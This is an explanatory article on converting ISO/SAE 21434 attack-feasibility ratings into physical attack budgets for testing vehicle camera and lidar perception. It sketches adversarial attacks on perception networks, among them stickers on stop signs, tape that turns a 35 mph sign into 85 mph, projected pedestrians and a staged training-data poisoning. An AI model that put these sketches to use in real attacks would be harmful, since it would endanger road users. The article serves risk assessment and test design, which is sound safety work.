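# Translating ISO/SAE 21434 attack-feasibility ratings into physical attack limits for vehicle perception tests

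## How does ISO/SAE 21434 rate the feasibility of an attack?

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, published it in August 2021 to replace SAE's 2016 guideline J3061. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the standard covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from concept to decommissioning and prescribes no specific technology. Carmakers and suppliers use it to assess what an attacker could do to a vehicle, how much harm would follow and how easy the attack would be. The standard calls this ease attack feasibility and rates it high, medium, low or very low, with high for the easiest attacks.

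Vehicles with driver assistance or automated driving perceive the road with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). A perception attack deliberately changes the scene, or the signal reaching a sensor, to make the vehicle misperceive its surroundings. For example, a printed sticker on a stop sign can make the camera software read the sign as a speed limit. An attacker can also project the image of a pedestrian onto the road to make the car brake, or fire timed laser pulses from the roadside into a lidar to make it report an obstacle in an empty lane.

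Before testing a vehicle against such attacks, an engineer must decide how large the sticker may be, how bright the projector may be, how long the attacker may stand at the junction and how many weeks the attacker may spend preparing. The attack budget is the set of physical and preparatory limits within which a tester may construct attacks. A feasibility rating and an attack budget both describe what it takes to attack a vehicle, but the rating is in points and the budget is mostly in centimetres, minutes and watts. Converting a rating into a budget requires knowing exactly what the points stand for.

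### The standard and UN Regulation No. 155

ISO/SAE 21434 was developed alongside UN Regulation No. 155. Under the regulation, a manufacturer gets type approval, the official clearance to sell a vehicle type, only if it runs a cybersecurity management system and has assessed the risks to the vehicle as a whole (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the regulation in June 2020, four months after the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 appeared (Stroud, 2025). It entered into force on 22 January 2021. Japan phased it in from July 2022 for new models that accept over-the-air software updates, and from July 2024 for models already in production (森脇, 2026, *自動車サイバーセキュリティ法規対応を支援、AWSリファレンス第2版を無償公開…VicOne*).

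The regulation requires manufacturers to manage the risk, and the standard offers a way to do so. Mackay (2021) noted that an annex in the draft interpretation document mapped the regulation's requirements to ISO/SAE 21434, and called the standard "a safe attestation option". According to SAE's notice in the front matter, use of the standard is entirely voluntary.

The 2021 text is still the only edition. In August 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed ISO's *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) as current, though under review. Krzeszewski, a co-convener of the joint working group that will write the second edition, expected work to start in 2026 and last at least three years, with no change in scope or structure (*Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, 2025). A new edition before 2029 is therefore unlikely.

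Work on two related documents is moving faster. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists UN working papers from March 2026 that propose amendments to Regulation No. 155. A companion specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, introduces targeted attack feasibility, the rating a design is meant to reach once its security controls are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected it to be published in the first quarter of 2026, and Breier and Hou still described it as under publication.

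### From asset to risk treatment

Clause 15 of the standard contains the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *道路車輛網路安全工程產業指引 第 3 部* (2026), a guideline from the Taiwanese vehicle manufacturers' association (TTVMA), reproduces the clause and applies it to a headlamp system with automatic high beam. A camera detects oncoming cars, and a body control unit switches the lights accordingly. The headlamp system is the "item", the standard's term for a component or set of components that implements a function at the vehicle level.

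The analyst first identifies the assets, which are the things of value in the item, and the security properties each asset needs (confidentiality, integrity, availability). One asset here is the signal that indicates whether a car is approaching. If this signal becomes unavailable, the automatic high beam fails and the lamps stay dipped, so the driver sees less of the road at night. This consequence for road users is called the damage scenario.

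The next step is the threat scenario, the potential cause of the damage. Here, an attacker floods the CAN bus, the network the vehicle's control units use to exchange messages, so the body control unit no longer receives the signal.

The analyst then rates the impact of the damage scenario on safety, finances, operation and privacy, each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The standard sets no weights for these categories. TTVMA uses the worst of the four ratings as the overall impact, which is a common and cautious choice. It rates the lost signal as moderate because the damage consists of light to moderate injuries, a small financial loss and partial loss of a function. A headlamp failure at medium speed that sends the car into a tree rates as severe.

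The analyst then looks for attack paths, the sequences of deliberate actions that could realise the threat scenario. Analysts work either down from the attacker's goal, usually with an attack tree, or up from known vulnerabilities. They give each path an attack feasibility rating and combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. For each threat scenario, the manufacturer decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (through a contract or insurance, say) or retain it.

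The most important detail of this procedure for perception tests is that ISO defines attack feasibility as an attribute of an attack path. The rating therefore applies to a particular series of actions, not to the vehicle or a type of attacker. If the attacker in the earlier example used a printed cardboard figure instead of a projector, the analyst would have a different path to rate.

### Three example approaches

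ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies that follow it to rate the feasibility of every attack path as high, medium, low or very low. It defines these grades only by effort: high feasibility means low effort, medium means medium effort, low means high effort, and very low means very high effort. The standard also recommends, but does not require, basing the rating method on one of three approaches. The scales and points for these approaches are in Annex G. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2024), a draft for adopting the standard in India unchanged, lists all the annexes, A to H, as informative, which means they are guidance rather than requirements. An organisation may also use its own scales if it maps them to the standard's.

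Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) complain in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the standard "only presents WHAT, not HOW". Many analysts fill this gap with the standard's example values, so those values are worth reading closely even though they are optional.

The simplest of the three approaches looks only at the attack vector, the route by which the attacker reaches the item. Access over a network gives high feasibility, adjacent access such as Bluetooth medium, local access low and physical access very low. The second approach borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scheme for grading software vulnerabilities. It multiplies numerical weights for attack vector (V), attack complexity (C), privileges required (P) and user interaction (U) into an exploitability score,

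E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U,

and converts the score into a grade by thresholds, which also put every physical path at very low.

The third, the attack-potential approach, adds up points for five factors: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment. TTVMA recommends the attack-vector approach early in a project, when the architecture is still vague, and one of the more detailed methods once the design has settled. The attack-potential approach is better suited to deriving an attack budget because it is the only one that records how long an attacker works, with what skill and with which tools.

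### The five factors and their points

The attack-potential approach comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a methodology for evaluating the security of IT products. Attack potential measures the effort an attack requires, so more points mean a harder attack and a lower feasibility rating. The table gives the example points from Annex G as Breier and Hou reproduce them, with descriptions condensed from TTVMA.

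| Factor | Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day | 0 | Finding the vulnerability, developing the attack and carrying it out take a day at most |
| | Up to 1 week | 1 | The same work takes up to a week |
| | Up to 1 month | 4 | The same work takes up to a month |
| | Up to 6 months | 17 | The same work takes up to six months |
| | More than 6 months | 19 | The same work takes longer still |
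| Specialist expertise | Layman | 0 | No particular skill; an ordinary person following published instructions |
| | Proficient | 3 | Familiar with the security behaviour of this type of product; a technician or experienced owner who knows simple, popular attacks such as odometer changes |
| | Expert | 6 | Command of the underlying algorithms, protocols, hardware and attack techniques; an experienced engineer |
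| | Multiple experts | 8 | Expert skill in different fields for different steps of the attack |
| Knowledge of the item | Public | 0 | Information from product pages, forums and the like |
| | Restricted | 3 | Documents that the developer shares with partners under a non-disclosure agreement, such as design specifications |
| | Confidential | 7 | Information open only to designated teams inside the developer's organisation, such as source code |
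| | Strictly confidential | 11 | Information known to a few individuals who need it, such as customer-specific calibrations |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Access at any time without limit, over a public network or physically, as an owner has to the car |
| | Easy | 1 | Ready availability but limited time, without going to the vehicle; Bluetooth pairing, for example |
| | Moderate | 4 | Limited physical or logical access without special tools, as to the diagnostic port of an unlocked car |
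| | Difficult | 10 | Very low availability and an impractical degree of access, such as opening a chip's package |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | Ready to hand: a laptop, a CAN adapter, a soldering iron |
| | Specialised | 4 | Not ready to hand but obtainable without undue effort: a high-end oscilloscope, a signal generator |
| | Bespoke | 7 | Made to order, subject to controlled distribution or very expensive: an electron microscope |
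| | Multiple bespoke | 9 | Different bespoke equipment for different steps |

A sum of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The table gives 17 points for an attack that takes up to six months, as do TTVMA and Breier and Hou. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10, but their figure appears in a passage on EVITA, an older risk model for vehicle networks, and is not part of ISO/SAE 21434.

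The difference is large enough to make a rating wrong. A proficient attacker who works from public information, has an easy window of opportunity and uses specialised equipment scores 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 8 points before time is counted. With 17 points for time, the sum is 25 and the feasibility is very low; with 10, the sum is 18 and the feasibility is medium. The correct table also has a large jump here, with no intermediate steps between one month and six months. If the same attacker finishes within a month, time adds only 4 points, the sum drops to 12, and the path rates as high.

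Elapsed time is the only factor that can move an attack path out of the high grade by itself. The other factors have maximums of 8 points for expertise, 9 for equipment, 10 for window of opportunity and 11 for knowledge, all below the 14 at which medium begins. The bands are also uneven. High covers 14 possible sums, medium six and low five, as Breier and Hou point out. Very low covers every sum from 25 to the theoretical maximum of 57, so an attack at 26 points gets the same grade as one at 50.

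Depending on the attack, the window of opportunity in TTVMA includes the time needed to find a suitable target, reach it, work on it and stay undetected meanwhile. When different steps of an attack need clearly different test benches, each made up of specialised equipment, the analyst rates the whole set as bespoke.

All the descriptions concern control units, data networks and chips. None includes an area, a distance or a light power, and the only physical quantity on the scale is time.

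### Adding up one attack

TTVMA rates two attack paths for the flooding of the CAN bus. On the first, the attacker uses a known vulnerability to break into the navigation unit over the cellular network, takes control of it and sends high-priority messages into the vehicle network until the bus is jammed. The guideline assigns up to a week (1), multiple experts (8), confidential knowledge (7), an unlimited window (0) and specialised equipment (4):

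1 + 8 + 7 + 0 + 4 = 20, which is low.

On the second path, the attacker plugs a Bluetooth adapter into the diagnostic port while the car is unlocked, takes over the driver's smartphone, and sends the messages through the phone and adapter. The scores are the same except for the window of opportunity, which is moderate (4). The sum is 24, so the feasibility rating is again low.

Choosing the points is much harder than adding them. The first path begins with a known vulnerability, yet the guideline assigns 7 points for confidential knowledge. If the vulnerability and the network layout were public, that entry would fall to 0, the sum to 13, and the grade would rise from low to high. If the attacker needed restricted documents, the sum would be 16 and the grade medium. An analyst could defend any of the three entries, depending on what the attacker can find out, so the grade is of little use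 to a tester without the five entries and the reasons for them.

### From the rating to a risk value

The standard requires a risk value from 1 (the smallest risk) to 5 and lets organisations use either a matrix or a formula to determine it. TTVMA uses the matrix below, which agrees with the values Breier and Hou quote from the example matrix in the standard's Annex H.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
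|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The flooding attack has low feasibility and moderate impact, which gives it a risk value of 2. In TTVMA's example, the manufacturer retains the risk and keeps monitoring it. If the analyst had chosen restricted knowledge and a medium feasibility rating, the value would still be 2. With a severe impact, the same change from low to medium would have raised the value from 3 to 4. Errors in the feasibility rating therefore matter most where people could die, and many perception attacks target such situations.

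A threat scenario usually has several attack paths, and the standard suggests, again as an example, that the analyst use the highest feasibility rating among them. TTVMA gives the example of a forged command that switches off the headlamps. The feasibility rating based on attack vector is high for the path through the cellular network, medium for Bluetooth and low for the diagnostic port. The scenario is therefore rated high, and because the impact is severe, the risk value is 5 and the manufacturer has to act.

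The rule makes sense because an attacker can choose the easiest path. A difficult attack on perception therefore does not lower a scenario's rating when an easier one has the same effect. For example, a threat scenario might be that the car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist. Spoofing the lidar with a laser may take an expert and specialised equipment, but if a projector from an electronics shop causes the same braking, the scenario receives the projector attack's rating.

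For threat scenarios with a risk value of 1, the lowest, ISO/SAE 21434 permits a manufacturer to omit conformity with the clauses on product development and on cybersecurity validation at the vehicle level, although the risk still needs some treatment. In the example matrix, a threat scenario with very low feasibility has a risk value of 1 if its impact is major or lower, and 2 if its impact is severe. Rating the feasibility of a roadside attack on a camera as very low may therefore remove the requirement to validate the vehicle against that attack, except where the impact is severe.

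## How have analysts rated physical attacks on perception?

Few published assessments rate how easy it is to fool a vehicle's cameras from outside. The most explicit one gives a rating of medium, with a few words of reasoning for each attack. That rating depends heavily on the method. A sticker on a road sign can be rated very low, medium or high under the standard's example approaches, and under two of them the rating depends on whether the analyst classifies the attack as "physical" or "adjacent".

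### Scenarios without a feasibility grade

Dede, Hamon and colleagues described five hypothetical attacks on automated vehicles in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In one, an attacker makes the car misread road signs or lane markings by putting stickers on them or projecting light onto them.

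The analysts graded the impact of these attacks as medium to high, because a misread marking can lead to deaths. Their grades for ease of detection ranged from easy to hard. They graded the risk of a cascade as low, since an altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, but as high for a break-in through a car's internet-connected head unit, because an attacker could automate the break-in and reach a whole fleet.

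None of these grades measures the attacker's effort, but the steps of the scenario suggest that most of it comes before the attacker reaches the road. The attacker first studies the camera and the image classifier, designs a pattern, perhaps tries several, and checks by physical experiment that the pattern works. The attacker then goes out and alters the sign.

Some attacks need only basic materials. Dede and colleagues also recount an experiment in which black tape slightly lengthened the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. An analyst would call this attack easy based on the tape alone, but might not after counting the work of finding out where the tape has to go.

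### Ratings of medium, and the reasons for them

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated attack feasibility in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. They combined a TARA with the hazard analysis used in functional safety, which covers accidental failures rather than attacks. The item they assessed is a camera perception module in a vehicle with at least conditional automation (SAE Level 3). The module uses neural networks to detect objects and recognise traffic signs, and passes its results to the vehicle's path-planning software.

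The table shows six of the nine threats they assessed.

| Threat | Feasibility and reason given | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker places a crafted object in the scene, which adds malicious noise to the sensor data | Medium: physical access | High |
| Sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High |
| Object unlike anything in the training data makes the network fail | Medium: rare input | High |
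| Fast-changing scenes, such as flickering lights, slow perception down | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium |
| Semantically inconsistent object leads to wrong control decisions | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium |
| Manipulated images poison the training data | High: easy injection | High |

A Medium rating is plausible for the sticker and the crafted object. The attacker has to go to the site and leave something there, which takes more effort than sending a message from a desk and much less than opening a control unit. But some of the reasons in the table are not about effort. "Rare input" refers to how often an object appears in ordinary traffic. In the threat scenario, the attacker deliberately puts the object in front of the car, so its rarity is no obstacle. "Detectable if monitored" describes a defence that the vehicle may or may not have.

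The high grade for poisoning is also open to question. Uploading manipulated images is easy for someone with write access to the training dataset, but most people don't have it. Dede and colleagues sketched an attack for an outsider, who shows several cars a fake stop sign that reads "SHOP" and waits for a human operator to teach the model not to stop for it. After the next software update, the attacker pastes an "H" over the "T" on real stop signs. Rating this attack as easier than an ordinary adversarial sticker would need justification, because it takes more steps and still requires putting a sticker on a sign.

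Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the risk levels rest on their own judgment rather than on incident data or validation by several experts, and say they deliberately kept the analysis qualitative. They aimed to find the areas of highest risk, and short justifications may be enough for that.

These ratings are not enough to set an attack budget. In the attack-potential approach, an expert who works for up to a month with specialised equipment, public information and unlimited access scores 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. A layman who works for up to six months with ordinary tools and the same access scores 17. Both attacks are rated medium, but a tester would need quite different budgets for them. Since Pavlitska and colleagues assigned no factor levels, readers cannot tell from the grade which of these attackers, if either, they had in mind.

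### Adding a factor for the neural network

Ghosh (2024), in *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, rated attacks on camera perception using the factors of ISO/IEC 18045, the source of the attack-potential approach. The item analysed was the function that classifies objects in camera images. Ghosh separated simple physical changes to signs and objects from artificially generated patterns that usually look normal to a human, and sorted the threats into spoofing, tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

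The dissertation also analyses the same function with STPA-Sec, a method that begins with a system's mission and looks for interactions that could make it fail. Ghosh then merges the two analyses. In the merged version, the impact depends on the kind of object the car misclassifies, with ratings drawn from real crash data, and the feasibility calculation includes an "AI robustness factor" for the algorithm. Ghosh presents the numerical values as examples, which can change with the application and the organisation's needs.

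The robustness factor is useful because a sticker that fools one neural network may do nothing to another, even if both cars carry the same camera and the attacker has the same skill and tools. The five standard factors reflect this difference only indirectly, for instance when the attacker needs more weeks to design a pattern that fools a robust network.

For a tester, however, the factor makes the reasoning circular. A perception test is supposed to find out how robust the network is. If the analyst has already assumed some robustness in the rating, and the rating limits how hard the tester may attack, a network that the manufacturer believes to be robust would face a weaker test, which would be less likely to prove that belief wrong.

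Breier and Hou found the same difficulty with attacks on chips. They consider a feasibility rating of such an attack to be a claim about how well the implementation resists it, whether or not anyone has checked. They propose giving no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it. For perception, this would mean deriving the attack budget from a rating that assumes no special robustness, then adjusting the rating after the test.

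Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, thought that Ghosh's approach addressed threats specific to perception but complicated the risk calculation. They added a different sixth factor, the vehicle's level of automation, because a driver or remote operator who can take over reduces the risk. This seems a poor measure of feasibility for a perception attack, because sticking a pattern on a sign takes the same effort whether or not an attentive driver later passes it. The driver affects what happens after the car misreads the sign, so this factor belongs in the impact rating.

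### Assessments outside the standard

Other researchers have graded attacks on perception without using the standard's scales. Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed more than 170 papers on attacks against the AI components of automated vehicles and introduced qualitative measures for exposure and severity. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that this is not a complete TARA. Grosse and Alahi mainly criticize the underlying research, calling for more realistic evaluations, more studies of whole systems and a better balance between sensors. The TARA ratings by Ghosh and by Pavlitska and colleagues have the same imbalance, since they cover only cameras, not lidar or radar.

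Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, divided physical attacks on perception into stages, defined risk metrics and computed a score for each type of attack. They describe this as the first quantitative risk assessment of such attacks. The motive, according to the abstract of the related report, *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, is that an attack can succeed very often in experiments and still pose little everyday risk because it is conspicuous, expensive or awkward to set up.

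These criteria are sensible for an attack that uses a projector on a tripod beside a junction, but they correspond only loosely to the standard's factors. Cost overlaps with equipment, and ease of deployment overlaps with several factors. A score based on these criteria therefore can't simply replace an attack feasibility rating.

A single grade may also not be able to express the attacker's effort. Breier and Hou cite work on machine-learning models in automated driving in which Schröder and Breier measured the extent of the damage and the attacker's effort with separate indicators, and concluded that the effort does not reduce to a single value. This is another reason for analysts to publish the factor levels along with the grade.

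### One sticker under the attack-vector approach

The following example shows how much the method can change the result. An attacker puts a printed sticker on a stop sign at a public junction and leaves. An hour later, a car that the attacker has never touched reads the sign as a speed limit and drives on.

Under the attack-vector approach, feasibility is very low if the analyst classifies this path as "physical" and medium if it is classified as "adjacent". The calculation includes no details about the sticker, the camera or the attacker's preparation.

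The difference also changes the risk value. When the impact is major, labelling the attack "physical" lowers the value from 3 to 1, which is low enough for the manufacturer to skip vehicle-level validation. When the impact is severe, the value falls from 4 to 2.

Labeling an attack vector "physical" can also lower a component's cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), the standard's optional scale for how rigorous the security work on a component should be. The example in Annex E derives the level from impact and attack vector. Breier and Hou report that a physical vector leads to CAL1, the lowest level, for moderate and major impact and to CAL2 for severe impact. The label therefore reduces both the apparent risk and how thoroughly anyone would check for a mistake.

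This is more serious because TTVMA recommends using the attack-vector approach early in a project, when a team screens threats to decide which deserve a closer look. A perception attack labelled "physical" could be dropped at that stage.

### The same sticker under CVSS

The CVSS-based approach appears to offer more room for judgment, since the attack vector is only one of its four inputs. Breier and Hou show that for physical attacks this room makes no difference. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the weight V for a physical vector is 0.20. The most favourable weights for the attacker in the other three categories are 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for no privileges and 0.85 for no user interaction. The exploitability score is then

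E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91.

Every score up to 1.05 counts as very low. A physical path would exceed that limit only if the product of the last three weights were above about 0.64, but that product is at most 0.556. Such a path is therefore rated very low however the analyst answers the other questions.

An adjacent vector has a weight of 0.62, which raises the highest possible score to 2.84. The table compares the two labels for the sticker. Privileges are "none" in every row because the attacker needs no account or access rights on the car. Complexity is low if almost any sticker works and high (weight 0.44) if the attacker has to adapt the pattern to this camera and this network. One could also argue that the driver participates by driving past the sign, so the table includes that case (weight 0.62).

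| Attack complexity | User interaction | E if "physical" | E if "adjacent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 0.91 | 2.84 |
| Low | Required | 0.67 | 2.07 |
| High | None | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| High | Required | 0.38 | 1.18 |

All the scores under the physical label lie below 1.05, and all the scores under the adjacent label lie above it. The sticker attack is therefore rated very low if the analyst labels it physical, but not if they label it adjacent, however difficult they think it is.

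### Which label is correct?

CVSS 3.1 defines a physical attack as one in which the attacker has to touch or manipulate the vulnerable component. In this example, that component is the camera system with its software, because the misreading happens there. The stop sign with a sticker on it is only an input, so the attack is not physical under this definition, even though the attacker's actions are physical in the everyday sense.

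"Adjacent" does not fit properly either. CVSS uses it when an attacker can reach a component over a network, but only from a limited area, such as Bluetooth range or the same local network. A camera does not receive the sign over a network protocol. "Local" is defined for attackers who read, write or execute something on the target system, and "network" requires a network connection that is not restricted to a limited area. None of the four labels was made for an attacker who changes a sensor's input.

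If an analyst has to choose, "adjacent" is the better analogy. Like a Bluetooth attacker, someone placing a sticker has to get near where the car will be, but doesn't need a key or to touch the vehicle. The same is true of someone using a projector or laser at the roadside. Because this is only an analogy, the resulting medium rating gives little information about the sticker itself.

Benyahya and colleagues chose the attack-potential approach because, they argue, the CVSS and attack-vector methods cover only software and network vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou also recommend an attack-potential method for chip attacks that require physical access. The attack-potential approach has no field for the attack vector, so a single label such as "physical" cannot determine the rating.

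The approach can, however, produce a third rating for the same sticker. Suppose a working pattern for this car is already public, and someone prints it and puts it up within a day. Time, expertise, knowledge and equipment contribute 0 points, and the window of opportunity contributes at most 10, so the feasibility is high. Developing the pattern in the first place may have taken up to six months (17 points) and expert skill (6 points), for a total of at least 23 and a rating of low or very low. These sums are illustrations, not published ratings, but they show that the approach's ratings at least depend on facts about the attack.

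The approaches also disagree beyond sticker attacks. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, by Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, cites a study of Annex G which found that the three approaches are neither equivalent nor interchangeable, and that risk decisions may suffer as a result. A published rating for a perception attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst names the approach.

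### Does a road sign belong to the item?

A stop sign and a beam of light from somebody's projector both lie outside the item because neither is a component of the vehicle. The sign usually belongs to a road authority.

Attacks with signs and light fall within the TARA, because the analysis protects assets inside the item and an attack path may begin outside it. TTVMA's attack on the headlamps began in the cellular network, which is outside the headlamp system just as a stop sign is outside a camera. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise treat the crafted object in the street as part of the attack path and the integrity of the sensor data as the asset under attack.

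The attack vector also depends on where the analyst draws the item boundary. If the item included the sign, an attacker who touched the sign would be touching the item, so "physical" would be the natural label and the feasibility would be very low. That label is not justified when the sign is outside the boundary, because the attacker touches no part of the item. Including the sign would therefore make the attack look harder under the attack-vector and CVSS approaches, even though widening the analysis seems more cautious.

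The boundary also limits what the manufacturer can do about the risk. Costantino and colleagues criticise the lack of a cybersecurity standard for road infrastructure as a whole, and warn that weaknesses there can endanger a vehicle whose own components are secure. A carmaker can't guard every stop sign, but it can have the vehicle check the sign against a digital map or add a second sensor, two of the countermeasures that Dede and colleagues list. In a test, the tester may therefore alter the sign and must judge how the vehicle responds.

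UN Regulation No. 155 gives some support for including such attacks. Its Annex 5 lists threats that a manufacturer's risk assessment has to consider, and Breier and Hou mention the manipulation of electronic hardware as one of them. That entry also covers manipulating the information a sensor collects. The regulation's example is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox's Hall effect sensor, which detects magnetic fields.

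Like the sticker, the magnet leaves the sensor intact and changes what it measures. The entry can therefore be read broadly to cover a stickered sign or a laser aimed at a lidar. A narrower reading would exclude these attacks, because the entry is listed under the physical manipulation of vehicle systems and the magnet attack requires access to the car. The wording allows either reading, but a manufacturer that relies on the narrow one would have to explain why false information matters when it comes from a magnet at the gearbox and not when it comes from a sticker in front of the camera.

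Existing reference values for hardware attacks can't supply the rating for a perception attack, even one that clearly belongs in the TARA. Breier and Hou state that sensor spoofing needs its own feasibility interpretation, and limit their values to non-invasive attacks on control units. Their arithmetic holds for any path labelled "physical", but their attacker profiles assume that the target is a control unit. They give an unauthorised third party a "difficult" window of opportunity, worth 10 points, because such a person can rarely remove a control unit and put it back unnoticed. That reason doesn't apply to someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign, because the attack doesn't involve removing a control unit.

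## How can a rating be turned into limits for a test?

A TARA rates the feasibility of a given attack, but a tester has to start from the rating and work out which attacks the car must withstand. For example, the tester might be given the requirement that making the car brake for a projected pedestrian should have low feasibility at most.

This reverse problem has no single answer, because an expert with a month and a layman with half a year can share a medium rating. Attackers with the same sum can differ just as much. Here are two, with their points in the order time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment:

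(4, 6, 0, 0, 4) = 14

(0, 0, 3, 4, 7) = 14

The first attacker is the expert, who can buy the same camera, study how its software reacts and spend weeks refining a pattern. The second is a layman who has one day, a restricted design document, moderate access and a device made to order. The layman can operate the device but can't refine the attack. A car might withstand one of these attackers but not the other.

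Five levels of time and four levels of each of the other four factors give 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,280 combinations. Adding up the example points puts 153 combinations in the high grade, 222 in medium, 211 in low and 694 in very low. These counts, and those below, are calculated from the points in Annex G and are not published figures. A tester who knows only that an attack is "medium" could be dealing with any of 222 combinations. Even knowing the exact sum doesn't help much, since 34 combinations add up to 14.

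### Six steps from a target to a test

The following sequence turns a rating into test limits. It combines example values from ISO/SAE 21434 with ideas from Breier and Hou and from the drafts of PAS 8475, but no standard prescribes it.

1. The manufacturer sets a target rating for the threat scenario, here that the car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist.
2. The manufacturer declares the attacker profiles that the target covers. Each has a level for all five factors and a position, such as a passer-by on the pavement.
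3. The tester works out what each attacker can make and do. A proficient passer-by with a week and ordinary equipment can buy a home projector, prepare images of pedestrians and try them out on a car of the same model.
4. The tester converts these abilities into physical limits: the projector's light output, its distance from the lane, the size of the image and the minutes it may run.
5. Within these limits, the tester builds test cases, including conditions that favour the attacker, such as a dark road.
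6. Before the first run, the manufacturer and the tester agree on a pass criterion.

Most of the judgment lies in getting from a person's abilities to centimetres and watts.

For a test, the declared profiles need more detail than is usual in a TARA. Breier and Hou declare five profiles with the item definition: the owner, a workshop, an unauthorised third party, an analyst with a spare unit from the parts market, and a remote attacker. Each profile describes the attacker's access and determines the window of opportunity, but leaves time, expertise, knowledge and equipment to the individual attack path. A test profile must specify those four levels too, so that the tester knows the attacker's resources as well as their access.

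To pass the test, the attack's success rate should stay below a stated limit over a stated number of runs. Suppose the projected pedestrian makes the car brake in one approach out of twenty. For attacks on chips, Breier and Hou count poor repeatability under elapsed time, because the attacker has to keep trying. At a busy junction, poor repeatability adds little elapsed time, because the next car arrives a few seconds after a failed attempt.

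### What a target of "low or below" demands

The natural source for the target is targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the rating required of the finished design. Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities in PWI 8475 CAL/TAF PAS, & PWI 8477 V&V*, traces the idea to a gap in the TARA, which may conclude that the manufacturer must reduce a risk but leaves open how strong the countermeasures must be and how to tell whether they suffice. The group writing ISO/SAE 21434 discussed TAF before 2021 but postponed it for lack of time.

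According to Krzeszewski, the manufacturer sets a target attack feasibility (TAF) for each threat scenario whose risk it decides to reduce. TAF 1 means medium feasibility, TAF 2 low and TAF 3 very low. The TAF and the impact together determine the remaining risk.

Breier and Hou say that in their experience organisations commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more. In the example risk matrix, bringing the value down to 2 requires TAF 1 for a scenario with moderate impact, TAF 2 for major impact, and TAF 3 for severe impact. Phantom braking that could kill someone in the car behind would therefore need TAF 3, the strictest target.

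Under the attack-potential approach, a target of "low or below" means that every attack needing 19 points or fewer must fail, because low begins at 20 points. A single successful attack in that range shows that the target has not been met. The table gives the equivalent requirement for each target. Its last column shows the result, explained later, of leaving out attackers covered by a stronger one.

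| Target | Highest permitted feasibility | Impact for which it brings the risk to 2 | Attacks that must fail | Combinations of levels | Profiles left to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAF 1 | Medium | Moderate | 13 points or fewer | 153 | 50 |
| TAF 2 | Low | Major | 19 points or fewer | 375 | 84 |
| TAF 3 | Very low | Severe | 24 points or fewer | 586 | 88 |

A car could meet even the strictest target, TAF 3, and still be vulnerable to an expert who works for two months with public information, unlimited access and specialised equipment. This attack scores 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27. The points for time rise sharply after the first month, so most longer attacks score too high for the target to cover. Of the 84 profiles for TAF 2, only two allow more than a month, and both describe a layman with public information and ordinary tools.

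This leniency ends once somebody publishes the attack. Breier and Hou rate a hardware attack for someone reproducing the known method, unless evidence shows that each new unit requires repeating the development work. If a tester adopts the same rule, the budget includes published patterns, however long they took to develop.

### Why nobody has to test 375 attackers

A test against a stronger attacker also covers a weaker one, because an attacker with a month can carry out any attack that takes a day, and an expert can follow instructions written for a layman.

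Breier and Hou define this ordering for attack paths and call it dominance. They write the levels that a path P requires as a vector,

v(P) = (v_ET, v_SE, v_KN, v_WO, v_EQ),

for elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment, and the set of damage scenarios that P can cause as C(P). A path P′ dominates P if

v(P′) ≤ v(P) in every component, and C(P′) ⊇ C(P).

In words, P′ requires no more than P on any factor and can cause at least as much damage as P. The definition uses only the order of the levels, so it doesn't depend on the points an organisation assigns to them.

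Breier and Hou use dominance to decide which attacks deserve attention. If an easy projector attack can make the car brake, the tester can set aside a harder laser attack that has the same result until the manufacturer has dealt with the projector attack. Breier and Hou call this remediable dominance because a control can remove the easier path.

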